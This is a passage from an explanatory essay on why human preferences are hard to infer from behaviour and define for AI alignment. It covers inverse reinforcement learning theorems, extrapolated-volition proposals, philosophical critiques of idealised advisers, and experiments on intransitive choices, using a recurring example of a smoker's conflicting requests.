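Armstrong and Mindermann express the possible harm as regret, which is how much lower the assistant's policy scores on the person's true reward function than the best policy would. Suppose the 11 pm order is the only decision, and the right choice is worth 1 to Dana and the wrong one −1. The assistant's regret is 2, the largest possible, if it refuses when she really wants the pack or complies when she really wants to be stopped. An assistant that tosses a coin scores 0 on average, so its expected regret is 1 whichever she wants.

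A theorem by the AI researcher Tom Everitt and colleagues extends this to any number of decisions. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, every policy the assistant could follow has, under some reward function, at least half the largest possible regret. The paper calls this "high regret". The theorem describes a worst case that Dana's behaviour cannot rule out, but it does not show that this case is likely.

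### Normative assumptions

The observer has to add assumptions that the record of behaviour cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely or about what counts as roughly rational. Examples include "orders placed during a craving are mistakes" and "people mostly do what they want". The Boltzmann model is also a normative assumption, although it looks like neutral statistics. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

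The theorem doesn't establish the stronger claim that opens Armstrong's essay, that humans have no values unless one makes strong assumptions about their rationality. The theorem concerns what an observer can deduce from a person's policy, which may not reveal every fact about her. If the pleasure theory of desire is right, for example, what Dana wants depends on how the thought of smoking feels to her, and someone who felt differently could act the same way.

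The theorem also allows some attributions to be better than others. Someone can maintain that Nora hates tea only by adding that she reliably fails to avoid it, and we have good reason to reject that, even if the reason does not come from her behaviour alone. Davidson's interpreter starts with the normative assumption that people must be read as largely rational. Interpretationists can therefore accept the mathematics and still claim that Nora wants tea.

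Looking inside a person's head doesn't avoid the problem, because an observer still has to decide what the brain's processes represent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and has to call or fold. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, and Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want money and think Bob probably lacks the tens, or she may want to please Bob by losing to him and infer from his confidence that he has them. If we could read her program and found that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, we would conclude that she wants money. But that conclusion assumes that the variable named "chance of winning" represents what its name suggests, and brains have no such labels.

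### Objections and replies

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem is consistent with the fact that people constantly infer one another's wants from behaviour and often agree. They say it applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they did not learn by observation. Evolution may have supplied these, since people have similar brains and can use their own reactions as a guide to other people's. If so, the assumptions should work best for ordinary people in familiar situations. To give a machine these assumptions, a designer must either state them or train the machine on the judgements of people who already have them. Programmers do the latter when they collect examples of clickbait for a filter, because they have to decide which articles readers click on without really wanting to read.

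Another objection is that mild assumptions would be enough. Nora could have poured the boiling water over her hand, and she poured it into the teapot. Anyone who grants that people rarely do the worst thing available can discard the account on which she always errs, along with a vast number of other reward functions. This is a strong reply to the claim that behaviour tells us nothing about wants, but many candidates survive. A list of constraints long enough to leave only acceptable ones might amount to writing out the answer by hand. (Armstrong himself went on to look for suitable assumptions, in a proposal for combining a person's preferences.)

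Mild assumptions leave little in dispute about what Nora wants, but they don't settle what Dana wants. "People mostly do what they want" produces a tie, because she blocks the purchase as often as she orders the pack. "People judge best when they are calm" favours her morning request, and "the latest instruction counts" favours her evening one. All three assumptions are natural, and choosing among them means taking sides in the way Schelling described.

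Critics have also objected that the same reasoning would imply that physicists cannot separate laws from starting conditions, since a short program could put everything into the laws and leave the starting conditions empty. Yet physicists do separate them, perhaps partly because they can rerun an experiment from different starting conditions and see which regularities remain. The equivalent experiment on Dana would be to change her reward function while keeping her planner fixed, which nobody can do without already knowing something about what she wants.

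A reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* objected on more practical grounds that researchers already know their methods may not recover the true reward function, and that the methods perform well enough anyway. This is a fair point about systems that imitate people, but Christiano explains why it is less reassuring when a system has to make better decisions than the person it learned from.

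He imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system must find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes the practical obstacles, and he considered it wide open. Dana's table would include what she would say at any hour if asked which of her requests should count, but it would not show which of those answers to act on.

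Better prediction doesn't solve the problem either, because a perfect model of Dana would reproduce her relapses. To serve her better than she serves herself, the system has to know which parts of her behaviour to treat as errors. That is why Christiano calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that if cognitive scientists ever had an answer, it would probably be that the question was not well defined.

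### When the model of error is slightly wrong

Designers who accept the need for normative assumptions can model Dana's mistakes, but some of the model will be wrong. This would be tolerable if small errors in the model produced only small errors in the inferred reward function.

Some ambiguity remains even when the model is exactly right, but it is harmless. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result, that behaviour identifies a reward function only up to a "potential". In a common notation, these two reward functions lead to the same behaviour:

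R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the person's situation, a is her action and s′ is the situation she ends up in. The potential Φ assigns each situation a number. The discount factor γ is how much she values a reward one step later, relative to the same reward now. If γ is 0.95, the later reward counts for 95 per cent as much. In effect, under R₂ she gains extra points when she enters a situation and loses them when she leaves, so they never affect which course of action is best.

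In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents with various known biases and compared an observer who knew the bias with one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality impaired inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, an agent that can look only a few steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because it cannot see a larger one further away. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more than the nearby one.

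Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found both worrying and hopeful results. They first considered tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any recorded set of actions, they could construct a hypothetical person who behaves arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose reward function is very far from the one the observer infers. This person departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions, and real people are unlikely to have biases that match the data so closely.

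Hong and colleagues then excluded such constructions with an assumption about how choices respond to rewards. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Under the precise version of this assumption, they proved that

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where θ* is the true setting of the reward function, θ̃ the inferred one, D the gap between the person's actual choices and the model's predictions, and c a constant that is larger the more strongly the assumption holds. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The assumption is not always true, and they describe a simple navigation task that violates it.

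Their experiments agreed with the hopeful theorem. In grid mazes and Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated players who misjudged how their actions worked, overvalued immediate rewards or were still learning. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash too soon. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate. But the reward to be inferred in this game was the position of the landing pad, a single number that the researchers already knew, and nobody disputes that crashing is a mistake. The result is good evidence for narrow tasks of this kind, but much weaker evidence for cases where people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

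Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions. Multiplying all of Dana's rewards by a hundred would change the numbers greatly without changing her preferences. Two reward functions made of tiny numbers can also be close together and yet rank everything in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance between 0 and 1 that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies alike. By this measure, if an observer uses the Boltzmann model, being completely wrong about β, the reliability of the person's choices, adds no error. But if the observer is wrong by any amount about γ, or about how actions lead to outcomes, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, and at 0.5 the inferred and true reward functions are almost unrelated.

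A small error in γ can matter this much because of potentials. Suppose Dana's γ is 0.95, her assistant assumes 0.94, and some situation, such as having a tidy flat, has a potential of 1,000. Adding this potential to her reward function changes nothing she does at her true γ, so the assistant infers the same reward function with or without it. But the points don't cancel at the assistant's γ. Entering the situation adds 950 points and leaving it one step later subtracts 940 after discounting, a net gain of 10 that can outweigh ordinary rewards of 1 or 2. The assistant must therefore be badly wrong about Dana's reward function either with the potential or without it.

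This result rules out a guarantee, but reward functions with such large hidden potentials may be rare. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one remains among the candidates. Much of their difference from Hong and colleagues is over which reward functions and biases an observer should take seriously, and that choice is itself a normative assumption.

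Discounting matters especially in Dana's case. If γ is constant, the relative value of two future rewards stays the same as they approach. Under hyperbolic discounting, which many behavioural scientists think describes people better, value falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones. Suppose a reward t hours away keeps 1/(1 + t) of its value, a cigarette at 11 pm is worth 4, and waking at 8 am the next day without having smoked is worth 10. At 8 am on the first day, the cigarette counts for 0.25 and the smoke-free morning for 0.40, so Dana blocks the purchase. At 11 pm they count for 4 and 1, so she orders the pack.

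One reward function can therefore explain both requests. But *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that for people who discount in these ways, inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough of the reward function to identify the best policy. Even an assistant that knew the 4 and the 10 would have to decide whether to weigh them as Dana does at breakfast or at 11 pm.

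### Attempts since 2025

Recent researchers have mostly tried to choose workable assumptions or to collect more informative data, for example by watching a person in several environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that, if the effects of actions differ enough between environments, what the observer learns will carry over to new ones, even when the reward function is not fully identified. This helps with ambiguities like potentials but not with the choice between planners, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer still faces despite already knowing what the person would do everywhere.

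An observer can also estimate preferences and errors together after specifying which errors are possible. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing repeated games. The possible errors include imprecise choices, a tendency to repeat earlier moves, planning only one step ahead and occasional lapses. If a systematic error is left out, the observer can mistake it for a preference. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) first considers whether an observer can identify a user's biases from behaviour at all. It criticizes standard alignment methods for treating users as all-knowing, when they may be learners with false beliefs who give too much weight to evidence they like.

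*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) starts from the premise that behaviour alone is not enough. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known or someone can label it, then training a model to infer reward from behaviour. This avoids the need to write down a theory of human error. The labels are easy to supply for a task like landing a spacecraft, but whoever labelled Dana's evenings would have to decide what she wanted when she ordered the pack, and the model would learn to repeat that judgement.

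*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption that a person already acts well with the weaker assumption that she is learning to act well. It proves that some methods can then infer her reward function in certain settings, and that no such guarantee is possible in others. The assumption suits someone practising a new game, whose later moves are better evidence of what she is trying to do than her first ones. It is riskier for a smoker. If Dana has ordered cigarettes on more evenings each year for ten years, an observer who makes this assumption will take the increase as evidence that she wants to smoke, although addiction could also explain it.

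## Formal definitions: attempts to write down what a person wants or would want

Behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants, so any definition has to include the missing assumptions. Some researchers define what a person wants as she is now, and others define what she would want if she knew more and had longer to think. Dana's friend is already guessing at the second when he refuses to give her the pack.

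### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, calls this request Fred's decision. He says Fred's volition is for box B, because Fred would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him.

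Yudkowsky calls the procedure for finding a volition a dynamic. Its input is a detailed model of the person's mind, perhaps a complete readout of the brain, and whatever else the machine knows, such as what is in the boxes. The machine then estimates what the person would want if she knew more, thought faster, were more the person she wishes she were, and had grown up further in the company of others. Her wish to be a better person matters most in moral cases. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is protecting people, but he actually hates Steve. Fred also believes hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

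Yudkowsky gives no formula for extrapolation, but he offers some measures of how well it has gone, which he admits are ad hoc. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, as when there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when she would turn the banana down if she got it and complain if she did not. Dana's order looks muddled, since she will be angry tonight if the assistant refuses and sorry tomorrow if it complies. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is today.

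The machine extrapolates what everybody would want and acts where the results agree. The strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the machine would have some reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but little reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky began to doubt whether these rules belonged in the first version of the procedure, since they could make its mistakes hard to correct. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* is a later statement of the proposal, in which the machine still acts only on what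 most people would predictably want. It reserves the proposal for developers who are extremely confident that they can aim an advanced AI at a complicated target.

Nothing about Fred or humanity settles which procedure to start with. Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to improve itself by working out what definition of volition people would choose if they knew more and thought faster. But somebody has to supply the first definition. As he put it, "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier." He accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, each best by its own criterion. If the procedure starts from what Dana says at breakfast about the kind of person she wishes she were, it will probably extrapolate a non-smoker. If it starts from her answer at 11 pm, it may extrapolate a woman who smokes without guilt.

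### Indirect normativity

Christiano replaced the estimate with an explicit thought experiment. Its inputs are a mathematical model of one person's brain and a description of a favourable environment, including a powerful computer. The modelled person spends centuries there thinking about what is good, and the AI takes as its goal whatever utility function, U, she arrives at. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). Nobody could count those primes, but the definition is exact. A capable AI might find a good approximation of U without simulating the centuries of thought.

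The AI's aim is then to maximize the expected value

E[U(w)]

a form that Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, considers as a principle for organizing a whole system. Here w is a way the world might turn out, U(w) is how good the person would judge it to be after idealized reflection, and E averages over the outcomes according to how likely the AI thinks they are. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, did not regard the proposal as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He presented it as the first precise goal, to his knowledge, that would not obviously have terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restriction.

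Facts about the person don't determine what the model should include or how long to run it. These choices seem like engineering details, but they could decide what U contains. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives hunger as an example. Hunger makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, which is a reason to leave it out, but being able to go hungry may be part of what makes people care about others' suffering, which is a reason to keep it. Dana's craving raises the same problem. A modelled Dana who never craves nicotine may forget what the actual Dana gives up each evening, while one who craves it for three hundred years is unlikely to judge calmly.

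*25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* objects that simulating Dana as a whole person would keep her biases along with her reasoning. The simulated Dana might also stagnate, slowly go mad in such strange circumstances, or become someone whose values are no longer hers. The talk's rival definition has the AI look for the decision algorithm that matches the causal processes in her brain, compresses her behaviour well and makes her as reasonable as possible. The AI then follows out the standards that this algorithm implicitly applies when she reflects. This avoids the centuries of simulated life, but "as reasonable as possible" is itself a normative assumption, and Dana may reflect by conflicting standards, such as keeping promises to herself and not being a fanatic.

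### Wants as hypotheses about physical things

An AI that starts with a physical description of the world must find Dana in it before it can work out what she wants. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) identifies how a system's physical or computational structure determines what it values as one of the open philosophical problems. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld 2015) proposes an answer for cellular automata, which are simple model worlds made of cells that change state by a fixed rule. The input is the world's entire history. Nothing in it is labelled "person" or "want", so every pattern in a finite group of cells is a candidate for having wants.

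Caspar Oesterheld treats each possible utility function u as a hypothesis about why the pattern is there. He imagines someone who chose the pattern in order to maximize u and applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

P(u | pattern) = P(pattern | u) × P(u) / P(pattern)

P(pattern | u) is high if the pattern is unusually good at bringing about what u rewards. Dana's body increases entropy, or disorder, but nearly everything else does too, so this is little evidence that she wants disorder. P(u) is how plausible the goal is before anyone looks at the pattern, and Oesterheld suggests lowering it for goals that take longer to describe. The pattern's welfare is the average of all the utility functions' scores, weighted by their probabilities. The output is the total welfare of all patterns at all times, which the AI should maximize.

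Suppose there are only two hypotheses about Dana's goal at a given moment: she wants to be smoke-free, or she wants to smoke. Let P(pattern | u) be 0.02 for the first and 0.01 for the second. If both goals were equally plausible beforehand, their probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3, so refusing to deliver the pack gives her more welfare. If the programmer had instead started with 1/5 for being smoke-free and 4/5 for smoking, the probabilities would be 1/3 and 2/3, and the assistant should deliver it. Oesterheld says these starting probabilities are ultimately subjective.

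His formula also settles the conflict between Dana's morning and evening selves in a way she might not accept. It counts a pattern separately at each time step, so Dana at breakfast and Dana at 11 pm each contribute their own welfare. If she craves cigarettes for two of her sixteen waking hours, and her preference about tonight is equally strong in every hour, being smoke-free wins by fourteen to two. Schelling thought there was no agreed way to weigh the two sides of such a person against each other. The formula weights every moment equally, but nothing about Dana shows that this is the right weighting.

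In Oesterheld's view, only the physical structure exists, and the "true" utility function is something we imagine in order to apply the mathematics. He also lists serious practical problems. Nobody can compute the formula, even for simple worlds. Vast numbers of trivial patterns with trivial preferences might outweigh everyone we care about. Comparing different beings also requires a common scale, because u and 2u represent the same preferences but 2u counts double in the total.

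The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy used a similar idea in PreDCA, a 2022 proposal whose input is a set of hypotheses about which programs the universe is running, including those that amount to people. The AI identifies agents whose choices could have prevented it from existing, selects the human ones and then serves their utility functions. For a program G, each candidate utility function U gets a weight proportional to

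2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy scores at least as well as G on U)

K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The denominator raises the weight when G is unusually successful by the standard of U. If only one random policy in a thousand would do as well as G, the weight rises a thousandfold. The definition sensibly gives very little weight to the theory that Nora hates tea, because almost any random policy would avoid tea better than hers does.

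Dana's lapses are harder to handle. Suppose the simplified Dana blocks the purchase in the morning and orders the pack at night, and that all four policies open to her are equally likely. If U gives a point each time she blocks, she scores one out of two. Three of the four policies do at least as well, which multiplies U's weight by 4/3. A utility function that rewards blocking in the morning and ordering at night fits her perfectly, and only one policy in four does as well, which multiplies its weight by 4. This function therefore beats U if it takes one more bit to write, but loses if it takes two. A change of programming language could easily make that difference, and nothing in Dana's brain determines which language to use. A longer record of her behaviour would matter more than a bit or two, but the definition would still favour accounts on which she is good at getting what she wants,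 so it would tend to count a regular lapse as a preference.

### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Armstrong, who had helped to prove that behaviour alone does not determine reward, looked in people's minds for the extra assumptions needed to infer it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he locates preferences in the models people use to think about the world. For example, a woman going to the cinema imagines the evening with a friend and without one, and judges the evening with the friend better. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because the mental model covers only a small piece of the world. She may say something different out of politeness, but her private judgement counts as her preference at that moment.

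The AI takes a large collection of such judgements, extends them to cover more situations, puts them on a common scale and combines them into a single utility function. By default, it adds up preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. It combines preferences about the person's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true, more cautiously, so that none is sacrificed too much. The person's preferences about her own preferences can override these defaults, within limits that make sure the process reaches an answer. For Dana, the AI would add the pleasure she imagines in a cigarette on the balcony to her dislike of the smell in her flat. If she also wants to be someone who isn't ruled by a habit, the AI would give that preference the extra protection.

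The rules for combining Dana's preferences are not in her head, as Armstrong acknowledges. He says that no single method of synthesis is fundamentally right, because people's preferences conflict, philosophers disagree even with themselves about how to resolve the conflicts, and people learn different preferences when they get the same information in a different order. So he tries to make as many of the choices as possible explicit. He aims for an "adequate" result, and his test is that small changes to the method should not lead to disaster. The test is sensible, but it would not help the assistant at 11 pm, because a small change could reverse its answer about the pack and neither answer would be a disaster.

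Armstrong's later work, introduced in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), is about how an AI should extend a concept to unfamiliar cases, such as whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. In a forum comment, Armstrong said this approach changes the aim of alignment from matching people's actual but idealized values to constructing reasonable extensions of them. If an AI has to construct the extension, there may have been no earlier fact about what the person wanted in the unfamiliar cases.

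### Where reflection might lead

The proposals that rely on reflection assume that Dana's wants would become clearer if she thought longer. Critics of Yudkowsky's proposal object that the result may depend on the order in which she hears arguments, or even her mood when she hears them, since either could change which arguments she comes to trust.

Suppose that Dana, on a calm afternoon, has no view about whether the assistant should obey her late orders. Her view starts at zero, and positive numbers mean that she wants the assistant to refuse. One argument for refusing is that craving distorts judgement, so she should distrust any reasoning that ends with her having a cigarette. One argument for obeying is that anxious people impose too many rules on themselves, so she should distrust any reasoning that ends with a new rule. Whichever argument she hears first moves her by two points. It also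 gives her a reason to doubt the other, which then moves her by only one.

| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument | What she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, then rules | +2 | +1 | The assistant should refuse |
| Rules, then craving | −2 | −1 | The assistant should deliver |

Dana has heard the same arguments in both cases, and she hasn't made an obvious mistake, since people normally judge a new argument partly by what they already accept. More time doesn't make the two results agree. If she goes over both arguments ten times in the same order, and the one she first accepted keeps its full force, she ends at +10 or −10. An AI could average the two results, but the average is zero, which describes a woman with no view, and Dana has a view after reflecting in both cases.

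The example shows only that reflection can work this way. Experiments in which people revise their choices are better evidence of how often it does.

One reply is that the AI should act only where the different paths agree. In Yudkowsky's plan, when spread and muddle are too great, the AI leaves the question open, calls a programmer or shuts down rather than guessing. This works for much of what Dana wants, since neither reflective Dana would want the assistant to order two hundred packs or lock her in her flat. But if the assistant leaves the question of tonight's pack open, no cigarettes arrive, which is what her morning self asked for. Doing nothing is neutral only when waiting does little harm to either side. The approach is also useful only if the paths agree about enough, which some critics doubt.

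Defenders also argue that several end points could all be good. If many different futures would delight people, an AI that picked one of them at random would do very well, and accepting several answers does not mean accepting every answer. Yudkowsky took this view of his self-consistent end points, as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. This is a strong reply to the charge that path dependence makes extrapolation worthless. However, it gives up the claim that reflection reveals the one thing a person wanted all along, and it needs a standard for judging which end points are good.

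Armstrong distrusts reflection because of that last problem. He told the Future of Life Institute that a person could approve of her new values after reflecting, however far they were from her original ones. He therefore wants to keep the result close to her present preferences, but without giving her a veto, because some of those preferences rest on factual mistakes. Others would stop the extrapolation early, at perhaps ten times as much thought as a person could manage, while different paths of reflection still lead in roughly the same direction. Both suggestions make wild results less likely, but someone still has to decide where to set the limit.

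A further reply is that reflection should leave a person at least as consistent as she is now. Dana already holds on to her money, makes plans and has opinions about which ways of thinking improve her judgement. If the AI only applies those opinions to her other wants, it is hard to see why she would become less consistent. This seems plausible, and the Sunday example supports it, because Dana starts without a view and reaches a stable one on each path. But the two views are opposites, so reflection may make her wants consistent even if there was no determinate answer to find.

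### Whether one adviser could know enough

Philosophers had argued about informed wants before AI researchers took up the idea. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good depends on what a fully informed and rational version of him would want his actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to choose clear fluids instead. Because the informed self considers what the actual person should pursue in his own situation, an informed Dana who felt no craving could still recommend nicotine patches. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing about the danger of a superhuman AI whose goals differ from ours, saw promise in such theories for machine ethics.

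David Velleman objected in 1988 that requiring a person to be fully informed does not settle how the information is presented. Dana could learn the risks of smoking from a table of death rates, a photograph of a lung or her uncle's account of his last year. Each could tell her the same facts and move her by a different amount. If a theorist asked for the most vivid presentation, a vivid memory of smoking with friends on a summer night would have to count too. So the form of an argument can matter as much as its place in the sequence, which was the problem in the Sunday example.

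In 1994 David Sobel asked whether a single adviser could hold all the experiences she would need to compare. To judge between two lives, she would need to know what each is like for the person living it, and that can depend on not knowing the alternatives. A woman who has spent her whole life in a secluded religious community experiences it partly as someone who has known nothing else, and an adviser who remembers years in a big city can't experience it that way. If the adviser tries the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but she would then be comparing them from another point of view, and nothing guarantees that it is the right one. Sobel also worried that such an idealised adviser might regard an ordinary life as we would regard life after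 severe brain damage, and want her actual self not to go on living it.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the process would change who the adviser is. A timid person may be unable to appreciate an adventurous life until she becomes less timid, and after enough such changes she may no longer share the concerns of the person she is advising. The advice could be excellent by the adviser's standards, but Dana could reasonably ask why a stranger's wants should count as her own. Yudkowsky's measure of distance responds to the same worry. He thought that in everyday life, a friend should not extrapolate beyond the point where the person would readily agree.

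If each adviser on a panel knew one life from the inside, no single mind would have to hold everything. But the panel would need a voting rule, and its members could not compare their lives directly. Asking for less than full information is probably more useful. Fred needs to learn where the diamond is, and Lonnie needs to learn that he is dehydrated. Each would change his mind at once, whatever the order or style in which he heard it. Dana already knows that smoking is dangerous and that she will regret the pack in the morning, so there may be no similar fact that would settle the matter for her.

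## Choice experiments: how consistent people's choices are

Attempts to define what Dana wants, or would want, start from the wants she has now. This is easier if those wants fit into one ranking. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people's choices could come from a single ranking, mostly with groceries and small gambles, where the options are simple and cravings matter less.

### A test for any set of purchases

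Suppose Nora buys tea and biscuits. In week 1, tea costs £2 a packet and biscuits cost £1. In week 2, tea costs £1 and biscuits cost £2.

| | What she buys | What she pays | What the other week's basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 4 tea, 1 biscuits | £9 | £6 |
| Week 2 | 1 tea, 4 biscuits | £9 | £6 |

In week 1 she could have bought the other basket and had £3 left to spend on more of everything, so her choice reveals a preference for the basket with more tea. In week 2 her choice reveals the opposite preference.

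Economists call the rule she has broken the generalized axiom of revealed preference. One basket is directly revealed preferred to another if the person bought it when the other cost no more. These links can form a chain, from A to B and from B to C. The axiom forbids any chain from A to C if A would have cost strictly less than C on the day she bought C. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases fits some continuous utility function that rises with quantity exactly when it obeys this axiom. (If utility did not have to rise with quantity, a function that gave every basket the same number would fit any purchases at all.)

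His theorem also provides a calculation. For every pair of purchases i and j, one looks for utility levels u and positive weights λ such that

uᵢ − uⱼ ≤ λⱼ × (cost of i at j's prices − cost of j at j's prices)

where λⱼ is roughly how much an extra pound was worth to the buyer on occasion j. For Nora this requires u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂ and u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁. Each basket would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible.

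A pass-or-fail test treats a mistake over a penny like a mistake over a month's rent, so Afriat later proposed the critical cost efficiency index. It measures how much a person's budgets must shrink to remove every contradiction. If we shrink Nora's £9 budgets to £6, the basket she turned down each week is only just affordable, and neither choice reveals a strict preference. Her score is 6/9, or about 0.67. A fully consistent record scores 1.

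Afriat's test assumes that a person's ranking is the same on every occasion. If Nora had tea-drinking guests in week 1, both purchases may have been exactly what she wanted. This assumption is what makes it possible for the test to find inconsistent choices, whereas the account on which Dana never errs allows wants to change with the hour or the guests.

### Cycles in choices between gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce cycles like the stamp collector's. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five gambles:

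| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in chance and pick the larger prize when choosing between neighbours, such as a and b. He expected the same people to pick e over a, because the difference in chance between those two is hard to miss.

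Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who seemed to choose in this way. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Tversky counted a participant as preferring one gamble to another if the participant chose it more than half the time. One participant chose a over b 15 times, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but also chose e over a 17 times. Six of the eight produced cycles, all in the predicted direction.

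Because Tversky screened the participants, the experiment cannot show how common cycles are, and he did not claim that it could. The results also depended on the design of the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the differences in chance were larger. Tversky thought similar cycles occurred outside the laboratory, and described a man who sets out to buy a basic car for $2,089. Each accessory seems cheap next to the price of the car, so he adds power steering, a radio and so on until the price is $2,593, and then finds he would rather have the basic car.

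*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) objects to treating a majority of choices as a preference. It gives the example of an academic who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has been teaching. Her ranking of places A, B and C is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. She therefore chooses A over B on two of the three days, and likewise B over C and C over A. Tversky's criterion would count this as a cycle, although her ranking on each day is transitive.

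They propose a different test. If a person always has some transitive ranking, which may vary from one occasion to the next, the probabilities of her choices must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For the academic, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A colleague might choose A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent and A over C 70 per cent. He would pass Tversky's test, but his sum would be 1.1. If his choices always followed a transitive ranking, he would rank A above B and B above C together on at least 80 per cent of occasions, so he would choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, not 70.

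Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 sets of choices that other researchers had collected from groups of people, often hoping to find cycles. Twelve sets fell outside the limit, but only four did so by a statistically significant margin, about as many as would be expected by chance. They also cite a 1985 reanalysis by Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne, which found that only one of Tversky's eight participants significantly violated even Tversky's own criterion.

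This is strong evidence that researchers have overcounted cycles, but weaker evidence that people's rankings are transitive, because a group can pass the test even if its members would individually fail it. If half the group had the cycle A over B over C over A and the other half had the reverse cycle, the group would choose each option in a pair half the time and easily stay within the limit. The choices of Tversky's participant also seem hard to explain by rankings that change but are always transitive. He chose a over c 70 per cent of the time, c over e 60 per cent and a over e only 15 per cent, which gives a sum of 1.15, although 20 choices per pair is a small sample.

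Later experiments suggest that cycles depend heavily on the options. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted the kind of rule behind Tversky's gambles. However, in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries for which a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices, even after they considered explanations based on variable but transitive preferences. They drew on a mathematical paradox, which a simple example illustrates. Suppose lottery A pays £2, £4 or £9, B pays £1, £6 or £8, and C pays £3, £5 or £7, each with equal chances. A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, as does B against C, and C against A. Someone who always takes the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A, without making any mistakes in applying that rule.

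### When the question changes the answer

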